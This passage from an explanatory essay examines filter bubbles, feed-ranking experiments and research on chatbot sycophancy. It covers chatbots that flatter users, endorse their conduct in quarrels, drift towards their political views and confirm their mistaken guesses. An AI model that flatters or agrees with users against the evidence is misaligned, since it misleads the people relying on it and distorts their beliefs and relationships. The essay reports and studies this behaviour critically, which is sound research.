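A loop this weak won't escalate to extremes within a few days. But the estimates are for news in general, and the loop might be stronger for partisan news. They also cover only one day's viewing at a time, and YouTube may respond more to a habit that lasts for months.

Yu and colleagues found that watching more news had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, support for democratic norms or the accuracy of people's beliefs. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they related attitudes to the amount of news each person watched instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups. People who choose to watch more news may differ from others in ways that also affect their attitudes.

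### Friends, writers and habits

All of these experiments randomly assign individuals to slightly different feeds within the same society, so they can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

About 12,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States got the feed with less like-minded content. That is one person in 20,000, so hardly any of a participant's friends were taking part. If a participant became more sympathetic to landlords, her friends would go on posting as before and might talk her out of it. If their feeds had changed too, they might have encouraged her.

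A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new feed changes each person's attitude by 0.02 s.d. directly, and people also move half as far as their friends do on average. An experiment on scattered individuals finds the direct effect of 0.02. If the platform changes everyone's feed, the total is:

0.02 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04

If people move nine-tenths as far as their friends, the total is 0.2, ten times what the experiment found. Researchers have no good estimate of this fraction for political attitudes on social media. The effect could also go the other way if people respond to changes in their friends by disagreeing with them.

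Ranking systems may also change what people post. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from these systems which messages will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. For example, suppose a tenants' union publishes a careful post about rents that reaches 200 people and an insult to landlords that reaches 20,000. The union will probably write more insults, and users with a chronological feed will see them too. An experiment that compares chronological and algorithmic feeds can't detect this effect, because both groups are reading posts that people wrote with the algorithm in mind.

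Clementson's argument explains how small effects on individual readers could coexist with serious harm to public debate, but it doesn't show that this has happened. It also doesn't particularly support the theory that confirmation bias is to blame, because writers will flatter their own side if the algorithm rewards agreement but try to annoy the other side if it rewards replies.

A platform could test for both kinds of effect by changing the ranking for everyone in some cities and no one in others. Friends would then mostly share the same algorithm, and local writers would have a reason to adapt to it, though national politicians and celebrities would still write for the whole country. The experiment would have to be very large, because its precision would depend mainly on the number of cities rather than users.

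Habits formed before an experiment may also affect its results. Nyhan and colleagues found that the effects of their intervention did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against a slow build-up. The experiment on X suggests the opposite, since the algorithm affected only people who had not already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues also mention studies in which people left Facebook altogether, though these can't separate the effects of the algorithm from those of everything else on Facebook. Leaving it in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

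An experiment on new users would be a better test because they don't yet follow anyone. A platform could randomly give them a ranked or a chronological feed from their first day, then compare the two groups' opinions and the accounts they follow a year later.

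## Chatbots that agree with the user

A feed algorithm can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question. If Ruth asks a chatbot why economists keep attacking rent control when it obviously protects tenants, her wording shows which answer she would like. This tests the filter bubble claim in another form, because she may get a one-sided answer without picking an agreeable source over a disagreeable one (link 1) and without the software having a record of her clicks (link 2).

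Whether she does depends on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that this training rewards agreement because people rate it highly. Unlike a feed, which adapts to what Ruth herself likes, a chatbot trained this way reflects people's general preference for being agreed with.

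Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean several things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists accepting false statements, endorsing what a user did in a quarrel, supporting a user's politics, and failing to question how a user has framed a problem. A chatbot might do one of these and not the others, so a result about quarrels may not apply to politics.

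### How a view gets into the prompt

Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, describe three ways confirmation bias can enter a conversation about health. It can enter through the wording of a question, since someone who asks whether chemotherapy is dangerous is asking for evidence of danger. People can also steer follow-up questions towards content they already believe. Finally, they can resist unwelcome answers, and a sycophantic chatbot may reward this by giving way. This last route has no real equivalent on a feed. Ruth can't change the economist's post by arguing with it, but a chatbot may change its next answer if she argues.

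Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues illustrate these routes with two sample conversations about a patient who fears conventional treatment and is drawn to "quantum therapy". Ordinary ChatGPT suggested ways to check the evidence. A custom version they had instructed to be friendlier and more engaging echoed the patient's enthusiasm. These two invented conversations show that a chatbot can respond this way, but they don't measure how often it happens.

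*AI Pandering* (2026) describes a larger test in which language models played users with different political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved towards their initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. The effect was strongest for extreme users. Real people may reveal less about their politics than the simulated users did, so these rates could be too high.

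### Conversation compared with web search

In an early experiment with real users, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. They randomly assigned each person to a conventional search engine or one of two GPT-4 chatbots, one of which cited its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.

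The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1 percentage point with the search engine and 15 or 16 points with the chatbots. People type keywords into a search engine and whole sentences into a chatbot, and keywords such as "sanctuary cities funding" reveal less about a person's view than a sentence does. The larger difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots make people more biased.

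The more one-sided queries had no detectable effect on people's opinions or essays. However, when participants later read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. Perhaps the search engine users had become more used to opposing arguments, since they had opened an average of 3.3 opposing articles and 4.5 agreeing ones.

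In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants a chatbot that expressed an opinion either matching or opposing their own. They compared these participants with the 75 who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favouring own view minus queries against it (percentage points) | 43 | 16 | 12 |
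| Essay sentences favouring own view minus sentences against it (percentage points) | 52 | 35 | 16 |
| Change of opinion towards own side (1–6 scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's questions much more one-sided, so something like the loop between links 1 and 2 can occur within a single conversation. The evidence that it affected their opinions is weaker. The agreeing and neutral groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, but this just missed statistical significance, and people were not randomly assigned between the two groups because the neutral group came from an earlier experiment. The agreeing and opposing groups differed by only 0.19 points, which could easily be due to chance.

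People also noticed bias mainly when it went against them. They rated the opposing chatbot as more biased against their views than the neutral one, but their ratings of the agreeing and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly.

### Effects on political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested link 4 with much larger samples in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). In three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal health care. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the user's view and others to question it. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

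Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while people who talked to the disagreeable one became 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people significantly more extreme. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can make people more extreme when it is told to agree with them, but not that an ordinary chatbot does.

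The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, validation and one-sided facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who heard facts for their own side ended up more extreme than people who heard facts against it. When the chatbots only validated or disagreed, the choice of chatbot made no difference to how extreme people ended up. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports Sunstein's idea that people polarise because they hear arguments for one side more than the idea that they polarise because they feel approved of. It also fits the finding that people generally move towards the information they receive. University of Washington researchers found that Democrats and Republicans who made political decisions with a biased version of ChatGPT both leaned towards its bias, whether liberal or conservative.

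These opinions are similar enough to those in the experiments on the copy of YouTube for a rough comparison. The sycophantic chatbot's effect of 2.68 percentage points would be about 0.027 on the YouTube experiments' 0–1 scale, close to the largest shift that tilted recommendations produced among people who already leaned one way (0.03). But the comparison favors the chatbot, because its control group talked about pets, while the YouTube control group watched political videos from both sides.

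### Quarrels with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026; preprint 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal conflicts rather than political ones. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that every one of these posters had, but the models endorsed their behaviour 51% of the time on average.

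Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn conversation with a sycophantic or critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

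None of these experiments had a neutral group, so the difference could come from approval making people more sure of themselves, from criticism making them doubt themselves, or from both. Cheng and colleagues' reason for this design is that people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 3,075 people, part of which lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic chatbots changed how people approached their closest relationships. Neither team measured feelings about political parties, so these effects can't be compared with those of feeds.

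### When agreement looks like evidence

A user can be misled by a sycophantic chatbot without any confirmation bias. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that rent control reduces evictions. The chatbot would agree with her 95% of the time if she were right and 60% of the time if she were wrong. If it agrees and she knows these figures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that she is right:

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

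If Ruth believes the chatbot is an impartial expert that would endorse a mistake only 5% of the time, its agreement will make her 98% sure she is right. The harm comes from not knowing how readily the chatbot agrees. A user who knows this can still learn from it, especially when it disagrees. In Ruth's case, disagreement should lower her confidence to 23%.

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which 557 participants tried to guess the rule "three even numbers". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and it showed them another set of numbers that was supposed to fit the rule. With the ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the chatbot instead showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points.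 The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of one that the researchers had told to choose examples that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by two".

In Wason's original experiment, people chose the uninformative tests themselves, whereas here the chatbot chose the examples, so its users could become overconfident even if they had no preference for agreement. But guessing a rule about numbers is unlike discussing politics, where people have usually heard some of the opposing arguments.

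The strongest contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or a conversation with a more sycophantic version.

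Without a conversation, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

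Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the chatbot and allow for its usual level of flattery, as Ruth does if she knows how often it agrees. Their evidence is that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, and that the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. In both their study and that of Rathje and colleagues, ordinary chatbots did not push people further in the direction they already leaned, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The results differ for chatbots instructed to be more sycophantic, perhaps because few people have firm views about laboratory investment games, or because instructions to validate a political belief produce a more one-sided conversation.

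### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

A chatbot can also use what it knows about a person's view to argue against it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed something else, and the effect was still there two months later.

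Unlike in the experiments on sycophancy, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, and they chose beliefs for which the evidence was mostly on one side. Participants had also spelled out their reasons, which let the chatbot answer them directly. None of these conditions will hold if Ruth asks an agreeable chatbot to help her write a letter in favour of a rent freeze. But the experiment shows that revealing a belief to a chatbot doesn't necessarily reinforce it, and that people can change their minds when the answer addresses their own arguments.

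### Which chatbot people choose

People may avoid a chatbot that corrects them. Rathje and colleagues found that participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. They also saw the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. Link 1 describes the same preference in how people choose articles.

People do not necessarily want as much agreement as possible. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The ordinary version already agreed with people most of the time, so they may have had as much agreement as they wanted. The researchers also tested 102 other models. All of them tended to support the user's leaning, but this tendency had not grown since 2024.

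Partisans could also choose different chatbots, as they do with Fox News and CNN. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers, and that more users trusted the models when researchers prompted the models to be neutral. The Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 8% Grok. It breaks these figures down by age and not by party, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats prefer different chatbots. But because so many people use ChatGPT, political differences in what chatbots tell people may depend more on how ChatGPT answers different users than on which chatbot they choose.

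### Language models that rank feeds

Language models can also bring some of these problems back to feeds. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave three models summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 that YouTube recommended next. They asked the models to rank the recommendations by how well they suited the person. The viewing histories came from 97 Americans, and the main analysis covered sessions of mostly right-leaning videos.

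The researchers measured how often a video that shared the viewer's political leaning ranked above one that didn't. This happened 50% of the time in YouTube's own order, which favoured neither kind, and 59–71% of the time in the language models' orders. A simpler program that matched videos by text similarity scored 69%, so the narrowing seems to come from closely matching a person's history and doesn't require a language model. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extremist videos up the list for these viewers.

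Ghasemian and colleagues then added an instruction to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. All three models ranked such videos lower than YouTube had, and favoured the viewer's side less than they had without the instruction. The new lists matched people's interests less closely than the lists made without the instruction, but at least as well as YouTube's own order. These results bear on link 2 because they show what a recommender would offer. Nobody watched videos from the reordered lists, so the experiment can't show whether viewers would have clicked on the videos or changed their opinions.
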